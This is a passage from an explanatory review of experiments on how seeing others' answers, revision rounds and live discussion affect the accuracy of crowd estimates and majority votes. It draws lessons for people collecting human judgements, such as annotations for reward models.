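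On those questions, majorities were wrong in 21 of 200 cases when people answered blind and in 40 when they could see the counts. The blind condition did better in seven sessions and tied in the eighth. If seeing the counts made no difference, seven untied sessions would all favour the same condition about once in 64 attempts. Individual answers, however, were more accurate when people could see the counts. The theory in the previous section predicts both effects.

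Frey and van de Rijt used the blind answers both to pick the 25 questions and to judge how well blind groups did on them. Questions that blind participants got right by luck were therefore more likely to be included, which biases the comparison slightly in favour of the blind condition. I doubt this explains the gap, because 19 of the 25 questions had a $d$ below 0.4, so luck is unlikely to have determined which side of one half they fell on.

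The second experiment took place online, with groups of 15 and of 100. The regressions in Frey and van de Rijt's appendix show how strongly people followed the counts. When the share of correct answers among earlier participants rises from 40% to 60%, the next person's odds of answering correctly double in the laboratory and rise by a factor of about 1.6 in the online groups of 15. In the groups of 100, they rise by a factor of about 1.6 for the first 50 people and 2.1 for the last 50. So people followed a given percentage more closely when it was based on more votes, as Yang and Grenier assume in their equation for visible sequences.

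People in the small online groups followed the counts less when their pay depended only on their own answers than when they had a mixed reward. This fits Deutsch and Gerard's result with the theatre tickets.

### Questions that most people get wrong

On the few questions with $d$ above one half, the same theory predicts that visible counts help majorities and harm individuals. Frey and van de Rijt report these results in percentages of correct answers:

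| Setting | Individuals, blind | Individuals, counts visible | Majorities, blind | Majorities, counts visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 40.7 | 56.8 | 35.0 | 57.5 |
| Online, groups of 15, mixed reward | 42.4 | 40.7 | 37.7 | 37.1 |
| Online, groups of 15, individual reward | 36.9 | 37.2 | 30.0 | 26.7 |
| Online, groups of 100, mixed reward | 38.3 | 37.1 | 9.0 | 30.0 |

In groups of 100, correct majorities became more than three times as common even though individuals did no better. Visible vote counts made the groups differ more from one another, so that in some of them more than half the answers were correct. Groups of 15 did not benefit in this way. Majorities also seemed to improve in the laboratory, but the evidence is weaker (p = 0.075), and individuals improved there too, which contradicts the model. Frey and van de Rijt suggest that a few early correct votes may have led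 later participants to look at the part of the problem that leads to the answer.

These results rest on few questions. Only five in the groups of 100 had a $d$ above one half, and on one of them, about the size of a square, 85% of people were wrong. Frey and van de Rijt designed the experiments for the easier questions and warn readers about this. The flaw in how they selected questions puts the blind condition at a disadvantage here, but the effect should be negligible in the groups of 100, where roughly 1,000 or more people answered each question blind.

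Even if the improvement is as large as it appears, 70% of the majorities are still wrong. A collector who knew which questions mislead people would do better to rewrite the instructions.

### Whether early errors correct themselves

Because their groups had 100 people, Frey and van de Rijt could also see what happens to early mistakes. On easy questions, later participants eventually corrected them. On difficult questions, wrong majorities persisted with no trend toward correction, even after 100 people had answered. Even the difficult questions in the main analysis were ones that most people got right without seeing others' answers.

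Van de Rijt had reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019), arguing that gaps between popularity and quality usually close. He reanalysed experiments in which the information people saw had at first heavily favoured inferior options, and found that the better options gained popularity in every experiment. He also ran a new experiment with enough participants for each trial to settle, and the better option eventually became dominant in every trial. He allowed for exceptions where the feedback is strong enough to prevent correction.

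The two findings are easier to reconcile with the simplified model in Frey and van de Rijt's appendix. If a share $p$ of the earlier answers is correct, the next person answers correctly with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\dfrac{d}{1-d}\,e^{\,s(1-2p)}},$$

where $s$ is the strength of influence. When the earlier answers are evenly split, the exponent is zero and the person is right with probability $1-d$, as if they had answered blind. For a question with $d = 0.4$ and $s = 2.5$, long sequences end up about 93% correct. With $s = 3$ they can settle at about 96% or at about 19%, depending on how they start. Easier questions withstand more influence: with $d = 0.2$ there is only the good outcome even at $s = 4$.

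The regressions imply a weaker influence than this. Their slopes correspond to an $s$ of about 1.8 in the laboratory and 1.9 among the last 50 people in the groups of 100, and in the model a wrong majority can last forever only if $s$ is above 2. But correction can be very slow below that level. Suppose only three of the first ten answers are correct and $s$ is 1.9. If $d$ is 0.25, the model's expected path reaches a correct majority after about 21 people. If $d$ is 0.45, the expected share of correct answers is still about 43% after 100 people and takes more than 350 people to reach one half.

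So the wrong majorities in the groups of 100 may have been recovering too slowly for anyone to notice. If so, van de Rijt saw recovery because he let his trials run until they settled. The estimates can't prove this, because people differed greatly in how closely they followed the counts and the simplified model gives everyone the same $s$. Whether recovery is slow or absent hardly matters to someone who collects five or ten answers per item, because they will stop long before a slow correction is complete.

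### A thousand questions

Both experiments by Frey and van de Rijt used about 30 questions, and the choice of questions affects the result. Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, used 1,000 questions on 50 subjects, such as the populations of countries, the breeds of dogs and the emotions on people's faces. They collected about 510,000 responses from 1,707 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. On average, more than 100 people answered each question in each of four conditions.

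Simoiu and colleagues compared four groups. The first saw no earlier answers, the second saw the three most recent answers, and the third saw three answers from the people who had reported the most confidence. The fourth saw the consensus so far (the median for numerical questions, and the three most popular answers, in order, for questions with fixed options). In every group, the first three people to answer each question saw no earlier answers. The researchers took the most popular option, or the median, as the crowd's answer.

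| What people saw | Fixed-option questions the crowd got right | Crowd's average relative error on numerical questions | Crowd's average percentile rank on numerical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72% | 0.22 | 66 |
| Three latest answers | 72% | 0.17 | 69 |
| Three most confident answers | 71% | 0.16 | 67 |
| Consensus so far | 67% | 0.19 | 63 |

The percentile rank compares the crowd's answer with those of individuals who answered blind, so a rank of 66 means the crowd beat 66% of them. By this measure, the crowd did significantly worse on both kinds of question when people saw the consensus. The other two conditions did not differ significantly from blind collection.

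Simoiu and colleagues attributed the damage to inaccurate early answers. They compared questions whose first three answers happened to be inaccurate with questions whose first three were accurate. Crowds that saw a consensus did not recover from an inaccurate start, even though people could see how many answers it was based on. Crowds that saw the latest or the most confident answers did recover. The result for the latest answers fits Hisakado and Mori's model, in which followers who see no more than the last two votes never create a lasting wrong majority. When people see only the latest answers, an early mistake disappears from view after three more people have answered, while a running consensus continues to include it.

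The results for the numerical questions are less clear-cut than Simoiu and colleagues' conclusion implies. The crowd's average error was lower with a visible consensus (0.19) than without one (0.22), even though its average rank was worse. The two measures can differ because every question counts equally towards the average rank, while a few enormous misses can dominate the average error. Seeing a median may have kept the crowd from such misses on a few questions while making its estimates slightly worse on most. Which measure matters depends on whether a few very bad estimates would harm the collector more than many slightly worse ones.

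### When visible votes found better explanations

Visible votes can also direct people's attention, which is useful when there is more material than anyone wants to read. Celis, Krafft and Kobe (2016), in *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems*, built two short online courses, one on programming and one on styles of art. Ten people answered the questions in each course and explained their answers. Groups of 25 then voted for the explanations they thought were good. One group saw the explanations in random order, without the votes. Three other groups saw the votes so far, with the most popular explanations at the top.

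About 100 new people per condition then studied the two winning explanations for each question, without seeing any votes, and took a test. Celis and colleagues judged the explanations by what people learned from them. They object to measuring quality by blind popularity, as the music experiments did, because this assumes that blind voters recognise what is good.

People who studied the explanations chosen by visible votes reported learning significantly more than people who studied those chosen by blind votes. Their test scores were also higher, but not significantly. Two professors of computer science and one of art graded all the explanations for usefulness. They graded the blind voters' choices slightly higher, but this difference was not significant either. They gave clearly higher grades to explanations that the experimenters, acting as experts, had picked, yet learners reported less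 progress with these than with the explanations chosen by visible votes.

I find this weaker evidence for visible votes than the title suggests. Each course had only one group of blind voters, so everyone in that condition studied the same two explanations per question. Another 25 blind voters might have chosen better ones, and testing 100 more learners on the same explanations would not reveal that. Reported learning is also a loose measure of learning, since people's test scores correlated at only about 0.31 with the skill they reported afterwards. Celis and colleagues describe the mechanism as unclear. Signs of herding were significant in the art course but not in programming, where few explanations were good and both kinds of voting picked similar ones.

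Their result is still compatible with Frey and van de Rijt's. In the two-option experiments, everyone saw the same question and both possible answers, so the counts could not help anyone find something they had overlooked. Voters in the courses had ten explanations to read for each question, and a ranking may have led them to good ones. It may also have helped them choose two explanations that worked well together, which grading each explanation separately would not do. An annotator who compares two outputs side by side is in a situation closer to the two-option experiments.

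### Correcting or keeping a single entry

In all these experiments, each person had to give their own answer or at least make choices that added to a running total. Contributors to Wikipedia and to OpenStreetMap, a map made by volunteers, instead change an existing entry or leave it alone. Mayer (2022), in *Expertise-Weighing of Judgments in Wisdom of Crowds*, calls this sequential collaboration. For example, one person might estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower, and each person who follows sees the latest figure and may correct it. The last figure is the result, with no averaging.

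Mayer and Daniel Heck tested the procedure in three experiments, using numerical estimates and the locations of places on a map. As the chains went on, people changed the entry less often and by smaller amounts, and it became more accurate. The final entries were about as accurate as the average of the same kind of judgements given blind. This is better than the wrong majorities above might suggest, since everyone had seen an earlier answer and nobody had recorded a blind one.

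Being free to leave an entry unchanged probably explains much of this. Someone who knows little about the Eiffel Tower can leave the figure alone, so their ignorance doesn't affect the result. In a plain average, they would have to give an estimate, and it would count as much as an engineer's. In three more experiments, Mayer, Broß and Heck found that more knowledgeable people contributed more to the entries, and that the final entries were more accurate when chains had more experts and when the experts came later. People thus weight their own judgements by expertise, so nobody has to measure it.

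As in Tu and Goel's model, it also matters that later people can replace earlier answers. If the first of the four reviewers enters 60, a later one who has checked the manual carefully can change it to 110. But a mistaken reviewer can also replace a good answer. If the last reviewer is sure that the manual contains 160 errors and changes the entry again, the chain ends at 160, further from the true 100 than the blind mean of 105. The procedure's accuracy therefore depends on how well people judge the limits of their own knowledge, and the last person has the most power over the result.

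Contributors may also defer to the person who made an entry instead of judging the entry itself. The preprint *Minimizing social bias with sequential collaboration* describes five experiments, each with between 85 and 878 participants, in which people were told something about the previous contributor. Information about the contributor's expertise, gender or group made no significant difference in the first four. In the fifth and largest, expertise had a significant effect, but it was smaller than the minimum the researchers had set in advance as meaningful. Mayer and Kimmerle, in *Minimizing Social Biases in Group Judgments with Sequential Collaboration*, conclude that sequential collaboration seems to minimise social biases.

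That conclusion concerns what people know about the previous contributor. Every participant still saw the previous figure, so the experiments don't rule out anchoring on the figure itself. An unchanged entry is also ambiguous, because people may have checked it, known too little to object, or not wanted the trouble of changing it. The collector may accept this ambiguity for a fact such as the height of a tower, if the final figure is accurate, but for a preference the final entry would hide the split of opinion that a reward model is supposed to learn.

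## Experiments in which people answer alone, then revise after seeing others' answers

In revision rounds, everyone answers alone first, so the collector has a record of what each person thought before seeing other answers, whereas a chain of corrections leaves only a single figure. The procedure comes from the Delphi method, which grew out of military research and which Dalkey and Helmer described in 1963. Experts answer a question in an interview or on a written questionnaire, a mediator passes each answer to the other experts, and everyone then gives a revised answer. The experts never argue face to face, which should weaken the pressure to agree.

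Delphi panels have generally done better than independent individuals, but results vary between studies. According to Becker's (2018) dissertation, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, the older studies are hard to interpret because researchers passed on the answers in different ways, and many let the panel reconsider while the comparison group answered only once. The panel may have improved just because its members thought about the question twice. Later experiments address this by having a control group revise alone.

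### The Zürich experiment

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, reported the experiment that Mavrodiev and colleagues later modelled. In it, 144 students sat in separate cubicles and estimated six facts, such as the length of the border between Switzerland and Italy, in each of five rounds. Between rounds, each group of twelve saw the group's average estimate for two questions, every member's estimate for two others, and nothing for the remaining two. Students earned money for every estimate within 40% of the truth, with more for closer ones, but nothing for agreeing with each other.

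Lorenz and colleagues concluded that seeing other people's estimates did harm in three ways. The estimates became much less diverse, but the error of the group's combined estimate did not fall significantly. The true value ended up nearer the edge of the range of estimates. Students' confidence in their estimates, which they rated on a six-point scale after the first and fifth rounds, also rose.

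The researchers measured how close the true value was to the middle of a group's estimates by counting how many estimates fell below it and how many fell above it, then taking the smaller number. In a group of twelve, the best possible score is 6, and the score is 0 if everyone errs in the same direction. Groups whose members saw each other's estimates scored about one point lower than groups whose members did not.

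For example, if each of the four reviewers moves halfway to the mean of 105 in every round, their estimates of 60, 90, 110 and 160 become about 102, 104, 105 and 108 after four rounds. All four are now closer to the true number, 100, than when they started. But a publisher who reads only the last round would probably conclude that the number lies between 102 and 108, a range that excludes the true number.

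Lorenz and colleagues note that the error of the groups' combined estimates fell slightly, despite the word "undermine" in the paper's title. It fell especially when students saw the average, and some of the researchers' significance tests supported this. They attribute the fall to the skewed estimates. For example, students estimated how many assaults Switzerland registered in 2006, and the correct answer was 9,272. The ordinary mean of their first estimates was 135,051, because a few were enormous, while the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, was 6,039. The researchers used the geometric mean as the group's answer but showed students the ordinary one, which pulled most of them upwards, towards the truth.

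Even the first estimates may have been somewhat influenced. They seemed to vary more when students knew they would see nothing from the others. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious when they expect the group to see their estimates. If so, someone collecting judgements would get more independent first answers by waiting until everyone has answered before announcing that answers will be shared.

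### Farrell's objection

Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, replied that individual students had improved. The Zürich team did not dispute this in *Reply to Farrell* (Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues, 2011). Average individual error has to fall if diversity falls and collective error stays the same, by the identity that links error and diversity. According to that reply, Farrell also suggested that the students' confidence grew along with their rewards. Rauhut and colleagues objected that students learned their rewards only after rating their confidence.

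The two sides mostly disagree about which measure matters, and that depends on who will use the estimates. If twelve doctors compare estimates and then each treat their own patients, individual error matters, so Farrell's point is the important one. A publisher who needs one figure should look at collective error, which barely changed in Zürich. Someone who uses the spread of answers to judge the group's uncertainty should worry about the truth moving to the edge of the range, but can avoid this problem by using the first-round answers if the collector saved them.

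The claim about confidence is the weakest of the three. Lorenz and colleagues compared students' confidence in their own estimates with the accuracy of the group, but the students' own estimates became more accurate. Showing that the students were overconfident would require checking whether their confidence rose more than their individual accuracy. It also doesn't matter much that students had not yet seen their rewards, because someone who has considered eleven other estimates has reason to trust the revised estimate more.

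### How one person's error spreads through a network

Each student in Zürich received information about the whole group. In many groups, people see only some of the others' answers, and everyone sees the answers of a few. DeGroot's model of 1974 describes what happens when people in such a network keep averaging. Person $i$ replaces their estimate $x_i$ with

$$x_i' = a\,x_i + (1-a)\,\bar{x}_i,$$

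where $\bar{x}_i$ is the mean estimate of the people whom $i$ can see, and $a$ is the weight that $i$ puts on their own estimate. Under very general conditions, everyone ends up with the same number, which is a weighted mean of the first estimates. A person's weight depends on how many people see their answer and on how influential those people are in turn.

Suppose the four reviewers put half the weight on their own estimate. In a ring, each sees two others: 60 sees 90 and 160, 90 sees 60 and 110, and so on. In a star, one reviewer at the centre sees the other three, who see only the centre. After one revision, they report the following:

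| Network | Reports of the reviewers who began at 60, 90, 110 and 160 | Mean | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 92.5, 87.5, 117.5, 122.5 | 105 | 25 |
| Star with 160 at the centre | 110, 125, 135, 123.3 | 123.3 | 544 |
| Star with 90 at the centre | 75, 100, 100, 125 | 100 | 0 |
| Ring, but 90 and 110 move only a fifth of the way | 92.5, 89, 113, 122.5 | 104.25 | 18 |

In the ring, everyone has the same influence, so individual estimates change but the mean stays at 105. In the star, three people give half their weight to the person at the centre, whose first estimate then counts for half of the group's mean, and each of the others' for a sixth. Further rounds bring the reviewers' estimates closer together but don't change the mean.

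The star can produce a more accurate mean than the ring. With 90 at the centre, the star's mean is exactly right, even though 90 is further from the truth than the original mean of 105, because the centre pulls the group in the right direction. But nobody knows that direction beforehand, and if each reviewer is equally likely to be at the centre, the squared error of the star's mean averages about 172, compared with 25 for the ring.

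Averaging alone therefore cannot improve the mean of a group in which everyone has equal influence. The mean can improve if the more accurate reviewers are more reluctant to revise their estimates, as in the last row of the table. Their first estimates then gain weight, and the mean moves slightly towards the truth.

### Networks of forty people

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested these predictions with groups of 40. People estimated things like the calories in a meal, the number of sweets in a jar or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats, then revised each estimate twice. In 13 decentralised networks, everyone saw the mean estimate of four neighbours. In 13 star-shaped networks, one person saw the mean estimate of the other 39, who saw only that person's answer. People in eight control groups revised their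 answers without seeing anyone else's. Pay depended on each person's own accuracy.

The table gives the average error of the group mean, in standard deviations of people's first estimates for the same question:

| Group | First estimate | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised network | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Control, no information | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Star whose centre pulled towards the truth | 0.56 | 0.32 |
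| Star whose centre pulled away from the truth | 0.84 | 1.01 |

Error fell in 12 of the 13 decentralised networks. Individuals improved more than the groups did. Average individual error fell from 0.99 to 0.76, compared with 1.00 to 0.97 in the control groups, so answering a second time explains very little of the improvement. The groups' gain was real but modest, at about 11% of the original error, and a smaller experiment could easily have missed it. The lack of a significant fall in collective error in Zürich therefore does not rule out a small improvement there.

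The mean improved because accurate people revised their answers less. Becker and colleagues found a correlation of 0.25 between the size of a person's error and the size of their revision, after accounting for how far the person was from their neighbours' mean. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, had seen the same tendency in the Zürich data. They propose that a collector who has both rounds give more weight to the answers of people who resisted the group. This should work only for questions on which resistance is correlated with accuracy.

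The median improved too, partly because people saw their neighbours' mean and moved their estimates towards it, which moved the median in the same direction. On the questions about calories, prices and quantities, this moved the median towards the truth in 21 of 24 cases, because most people guess too low and the few large guesses raise the mean. On the questions about percentages, which have no such consistent skew, the median moved towards the truth in only 18 of 35 cases.

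In the star-shaped networks, the person at the centre pulled the group towards the truth on 30 questions and away from it on 27, a nearly even split. Choosing a more accurate person for the centre would have been difficult, because people who were accurate on one kind of question were hardly more accurate than others on another kind. The average correlations were 0.04 and 0.03 for the two sets of questions.

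In the first revision, people typically moved 37% of the way towards their neighbours' mean, close to the 39% average from studies of advice. In the second they moved 26% of the way, and about a third did not move at all. These figures leave out the minority who moved away from their neighbours' mean or past it. *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour* (2016) reports a similar pattern for groups of six who estimated proportions. On a scale of 0 to 100, the median individual error was 11.9 at first, 10.0 after one revision and 9.8 after two, so a third round of answers adds very little accuracy for as much effort as the second.

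### When the first estimates are skewed

Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralisation the key network property behind the wisdom of the crowd. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reply that no network is best for every question. They write the group's final estimate as

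$$\omega\,x_1 + (1-\omega)\,m,$$

where $x_1$ is the first estimate of the most influential person, $m$ is the mean of everyone's first estimates, and $\omega$ runs from 0, where everyone has equal influence, to 1, where a single person decides.

Suppose the truth is 100, nine people estimate 90 and a tenth estimates 2,000. The mean is 281. If $\omega$ is one third and the influential person is one of the nine, the group's estimate falls to about 217, which is closer to the truth because the extreme estimate has less weight. If the influential person is chosen at random, the probability of this improvement is nine in ten.

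Almaatouq and colleagues reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and 687 group estimates. For each question, they checked whether the first estimates better fitted a normal curve or a log-normal one, which has a long tail of high values. Groups with more centralised influence had smaller errors when the log-normal curve fitted better, as it did for most questions, while groups with more equal influence had smaller errors when the normal curve fitted better.

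The reanalysis depends on a debatable assumption. Almaatouq and colleagues treat the mean of the blind answers as giving everyone equal influence, and any exchange of answers as more centralised. They reason that some people are always more persuasive or more stubborn than others, even if everyone has the same number of neighbours. On this view, the decentralised networks of forty also improved through unequal influence, because accurate people resisted changing their answers more than others did.

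Almaatouq and colleagues' theoretical results also depend on counting how often centralisation helps instead of how much. In the example, the tenth case puts the person who said 2,000 in the influential position, and the group's estimate rises to 854. Centralisation helps in 90% of cases but more than doubles the average squared error. They acknowledge that other measures of loss can change the ranking of networks.

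Someone who only wants a good combined estimate can simply take the median of the ten blind answers, which is 90, without any social influence. The finding matters more for groups that will talk or share figures anyway. If such a group regularly handles the same kind of question, Almaatouq and colleagues suggest using past results and feedback to decide how much influence its members should have. However, the low correlations in the networks of forty suggest that a good record on one kind of question may be a poor guide to performance on another.

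### Questions with two options

Someone choosing between two answers can only switch or stay, not move part of the way towards the group, so the tendency that helped the numerical groups may disappear. Becker points to evidence that, on questions with two options, confident people are more often right only if the majority is right. On a misleading question, people in the wrong majority would then be more confident and less likely to switch. He suggested in 2018 that groups may correct wrong numerical estimates but give more wrong answers to such questions, and said he had found no experiment on this.

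Becker and colleagues later ran the experiment that Yang and Grenier reanalysed. Seeing others' answers helped groups that started out mostly right, which fits the first half of that reasoning. *Social Influence Strengthens Crowd Wisdom Under Voting* finds that social influence improves majority votes in general, but this result comes from computer simulations, so it depends on how the simulated people weigh one another's opinions.

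The gain is also of limited use to a collector, because the majority in such a group was already right before anyone revised. A collector who sees the first votes split 13 to 8 doesn't know whether the majority is right, and revision will probably make the majority look more convincing whether it is or not.

### Showing an average or every answer

Anyone using revision rounds has to choose what to show people. In the Zürich experiment, the correct answer moved further towards the edge of the range of estimates when students saw only the average than when they saw every estimate. The average was also easy to manipulate. A few students entered absurdly high numbers to see how far they could push it, and the researchers had to delete these "fun moves" from the data.

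In *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) compared showing people others' individual estimates with showing them only the average. They asked 216 people, in groups of 12, to estimate 42 quantities, such as the number of marbles in a jar or stars in the Milky Way. After a first estimate, each person received information about the estimates of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 others and answered again. Some groups saw these estimates as a sorted list, some saw them as an unsorted list, and some saw only their geometric mean and how many estimates it included.

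The researchers measured revisions on a logarithmic scale, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 counts as much as going from 10,000 to 20,000. If someone who first estimated 5,000 sees a mean of 20,000 and gives it a weight of 0.4, the new estimate is about 8,700.

People gave more weight to an average of others' answers than to a list of the individual answers. They also followed an average more closely when it included more answers, although this effect levelled off at about three to five. Accuracy improved by similar amounts with all the displays, so a collector who wants to preserve diversity has good reason to show the individual answers instead of an average.

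What people see on some questions may also affect how they answer other questions. When only one other person's estimate was available, all three displays were the same. Yet when people who saw sorted lists on other questions changed their answers, they moved less towards that estimate. Jayles and colleagues suggest that repeatedly seeing how much the others disagreed may have lowered their trust.

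In both kinds of display, people were more willing to raise their estimates than to lower them. This helps when a group underestimates, as people usually do with large quantities. *Crowd control* (2021) found the same asymmetry but cautions that it may depend on the design of the experiments. If the asymmetry is general, revision would make estimates worse on questions where people already guess too high. The same paper reports that people gave more weight to others' estimates the further these were from their own, but it cites two studies that found the opposite for large distances.

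Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013), in *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, observed how 59 people revised their answers to factual questions after learning what others had answered and how confident those others were. In the model the researchers built from these revisions, opinions sometimes converge over repeated rounds and sometimes split.

### Rewards for individuals and for groups

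The students in Zürich and the people in the networks of forty earned money for their own accuracy, which gave them a reason to move towards the average. Suppose only the reviewer who estimated 60 revises, and moves halfway to the group's mean of 105. That reviewer's error falls from 40 to 17.5, but the mean rises to about 110.6, so its error more than doubles. A reviewer paid for their own accuracy should still make the change, but one paid for the accuracy of the mean would often do better to leave their estimate alone, since the others' errors may balance it.

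*Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* (2019) reports that people conform more when they are rewarded individually, and that the group's decisions suffer. Rewarding the group instead does not reliably prevent this. People also conformed more when Deutsch and Gerard offered groups theatre tickets, and when Frey and van de Rijt used a mixed reward in small online groups.

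The theatre tickets, however, went to the groups whose members made the fewest individual errors, so nobody could help their group by being wrong in a different direction from the others. A group reward gives people a reason to keep their own estimates only if the reward depends on the combined answer. People also have to understand that an estimate far from everyone else's can make the average more accurate, and few would work that out for themselves.

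## Studies of live discussion among estimators and annotators

Live discussion lets people exchange reasons, questions and corrections as well as answers. In revision rounds, a reviewer can see that a colleague estimated 160 errors but not why. In discussion, the colleague can explain that they found eight errors on five pages of a hundred-page manual, and someone else can object that those pages come from the worst chapter. But discussion can also mislead people in new ways. A confident or talkative person may dominate, the first figure mentioned may become everyone's starting point, and people may agree just to end the conversation. According to Silver (2021), some scholars consider face-to-face discussion incompatible with good group judgement, while others believe it exposes errors that people working alone would keep making.

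### What ninety seconds of chat added

Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, modelled their experiment on the Zürich one but let people talk. Students at the University of Pennsylvania estimated 16 quantities, such as the height of the tallest building and the percentage of Americans with a pet. There were three conditions, each with 92 to 96 students, and everyone first answered without seeing anyone else's estimates. In two conditions, groups of 8 to 10 then chatted online for 90 seconds about each question, and each member answered again in private. The researchers paid students for their own accuracy in one of these conditions and for the accuracy of their group's median in the other. In the third condition, students answered twice without any contact.

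In both chat conditions, students' second estimates were significantly more accurate than their first on 12 of the 16 questions, while students who worked alone did not improve on any. When students estimated the height of the tallest building (2,723 feet), the median error fell from 1,723 feet to 1,148 among those who chatted and were paid for their own accuracy. Paying students for the accuracy of their group's median instead made no consistent difference.

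These tests concern individual accuracy, which Farrell had already found to improve in Zürich. Gürçay and colleagues reanalysed the Zürich data with their own measure of error and found a benefit there too. With the Zürich measure, their own results looked much like the Zürich ones, so the two experiments hardly conflict. The tests also treat students who had just chatted with one another as independent. With only about ten groups per condition, this makes the results less certain than they look.

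On some questions, the students' estimates moved closer together without becoming more accurate. For example, 63% of Americans had a pet. After the chat, the standard deviation of the students' estimates of this figure fell from 17 or 18 percentage points to 11, but the median error stayed at 23 points in one condition and rose from 23 to 25 in the other. The same happened with estimates of the percentage of Americans who paid no income tax because they earned too little.

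It is also unclear how much the talking itself contributed, because the chat page showed a table of everyone's first estimates and confidence. Gürçay and colleagues describe the revisions with the formula

$$\text{second estimate}=\frac{c}{n}\,(\text{first estimate})+\frac{n-c}{n}\,(\text{group median}),$$

where $n$ is the size of the group and $c$ is how many of the others the person expects to do worse. A student in a group of ten who expects to beat four people, and who first guessed 1,000 feet when the median was 2,000, should move to 1,600. The formula predicts an improvement on 15 of the 16 questions, and it has no place for reasons at all.

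Three raters also sorted the lines of chat into categories, such as giving an estimate or questioning a claim. These categories explained only about 3% of the variation in the groups' accuracy, and the raters agreed no better than chance on one category that seemed to matter, changing an estimate. A Delphi experiment that Best published in 1974, cited by Gürçay and colleagues, provides better evidence for the value of reasons. Panels that received reasons along with the figures were more accurate than panels that received only figures.

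Confidence did not rise consistently after the chat, whereas it had risen in Zürich. However, the chatting students rated their confidence by saying how many group members would do worse than them. Everyone's estimate can improve without changing anyone's rank, so this question could easily miss the kind of increase the Zürich students reported.

### Answering before talking

The students in Pennsylvania wrote down an estimate before they chatted. In *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads*, Minson, Mueller and Larrick (2018) tested how much this first step matters. They compared the estimates pairs reached together with the average of two independent estimates. Discussion could do better or worse than averaging, depending on the question and on whether the two people had first answered separately.

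Minson and colleagues found that when pairs had not made individual estimates first, discussion significantly harmed accuracy on every type of question, because the pairs considered too narrow a range of answers. The same could happen to the reviewers. If one opens with "about 60", the conversation may turn to whether 60 or 80 is more plausible, and the person who would have written 160 may never mention it. Writing down a private estimate before the discussion takes a few seconds and would protect against this anchoring on a spoken figure.

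When people did answer first, the benefit of discussion depended on the type of question. *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads* found that discussion helped pairs avoid or remove egregious errors on questions with a wide range of possible answers, but did about as well as averaging on questions with a natural limit. A partner has less to catch when the answer is a percentage, which can't be wrong by more than 100 points, than when it is an estimate of London's population, which can be wrong by a factor of a hundred. The chat experiment had a similar result. On six of its nine open-ended questions, but only two of the seven about percentages, students in both chat conditions were significantly more accurate than students who had worked alone. If catching wild guesses is the main benefit, a collector can get part of it more easily by taking the median of blind answers.

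Talking can also make people less willing to listen to outsiders. *When two heads are worse than one* (Bownds, 2012) quotes the summary of an experiment in which Minson and Mueller showed individuals and pairs an outsider's estimate. Pairs were more confident than individuals and gave the outsider's estimate less weight, but they were no better at telling whose estimate was more accurate. The pairs' revised estimates would have been significantly better if they had given the outsider's estimate as much weight as individuals did.

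In a reply to critics, Minson and Mueller argue that the two opinions behind each pair's estimate were not independent, because the partners had talked without first committing to individual estimates and each person's contribution already reflected the other's. Had the opinions been independent, a pair would have had good reason to give an outsider's estimate less weight. Anyone collecting judgements who counts such a pair's answer as two votes would also be wrongly treating the opinions as independent.

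Minson, Liberman and Ross (2011), in *Two to tango*, found that people moved their estimates further towards their partner's, and gained more accuracy, when they asked about the basis of the partner's estimate than when they explained their own.

### Many small groups instead of one large one

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment with 5,180 audience members at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires in September 2015. They first answered eight questions alone, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five, each with a silent moderator who wrote down the results, and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the eight. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again individually.

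The average of four group answers, which represent 20 people, had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 blind answers. On the four questions that nobody discussed, answering a second time reduced the error of the average by less than 3%, so a second chance to think explains little of the gain.

Adding more blind answers cannot produce the same gain if most people err in the same direction. Suppose blind estimates are on average 30 too low and have a variance of 2,500, while group answers are only 15 too low and have a variance of 1,800. If no two answers influence one another, the formula for expected squared error (bias squared plus variance divided by the number of answers) gives the following:

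| People | Average of blind answers | Average of group answers (five people each) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,400 | 2,025 |
| 10 | 1,150 | 1,125 |
| 20 | 1,025 | 675 |
| 1,400 | 902 | 231 |

These numbers are invented, but they match what Navajas and colleagues observed. One or two group answers were no better than the blind answers of five or ten people, but three or more were better. Discussion made answers more alike within each group but more different between groups, so relying on a single group was risky. Averaging across groups removed most of the extra variance and kept the lower bias. For the same reason, the revised individual answers of five people, each from a different group, were more accurate than the blind answers of the whole audience.

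Some of the paper's p-values, including one of $10^{-96}$, make the evidence for lower bias look stronger than it is. They come from drawing 1,000 random samples from the same 280 groups, so they are little evidence that other questions would give the same result. The direct test of whether group answers were less biased than the average of their members' first estimates gave p = 0.03. Only four questions were open for discussion, and fewer than a third of the groups had complete data. Navajas and colleagues repeated the procedure with 100 university students on the same questions, and four of their group answers also beat the blind average of the whole audience. This makes the result more credible only for these questions.

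### Swarms and linked chat rooms

*Towards Collective Superintelligence, a pilot study* (Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann, 2023) describes two systems that connect everyone in real time, whereas the groups in Buenos Aires never spoke to one another. All three authors work for Unanimous AI, which sells such systems.

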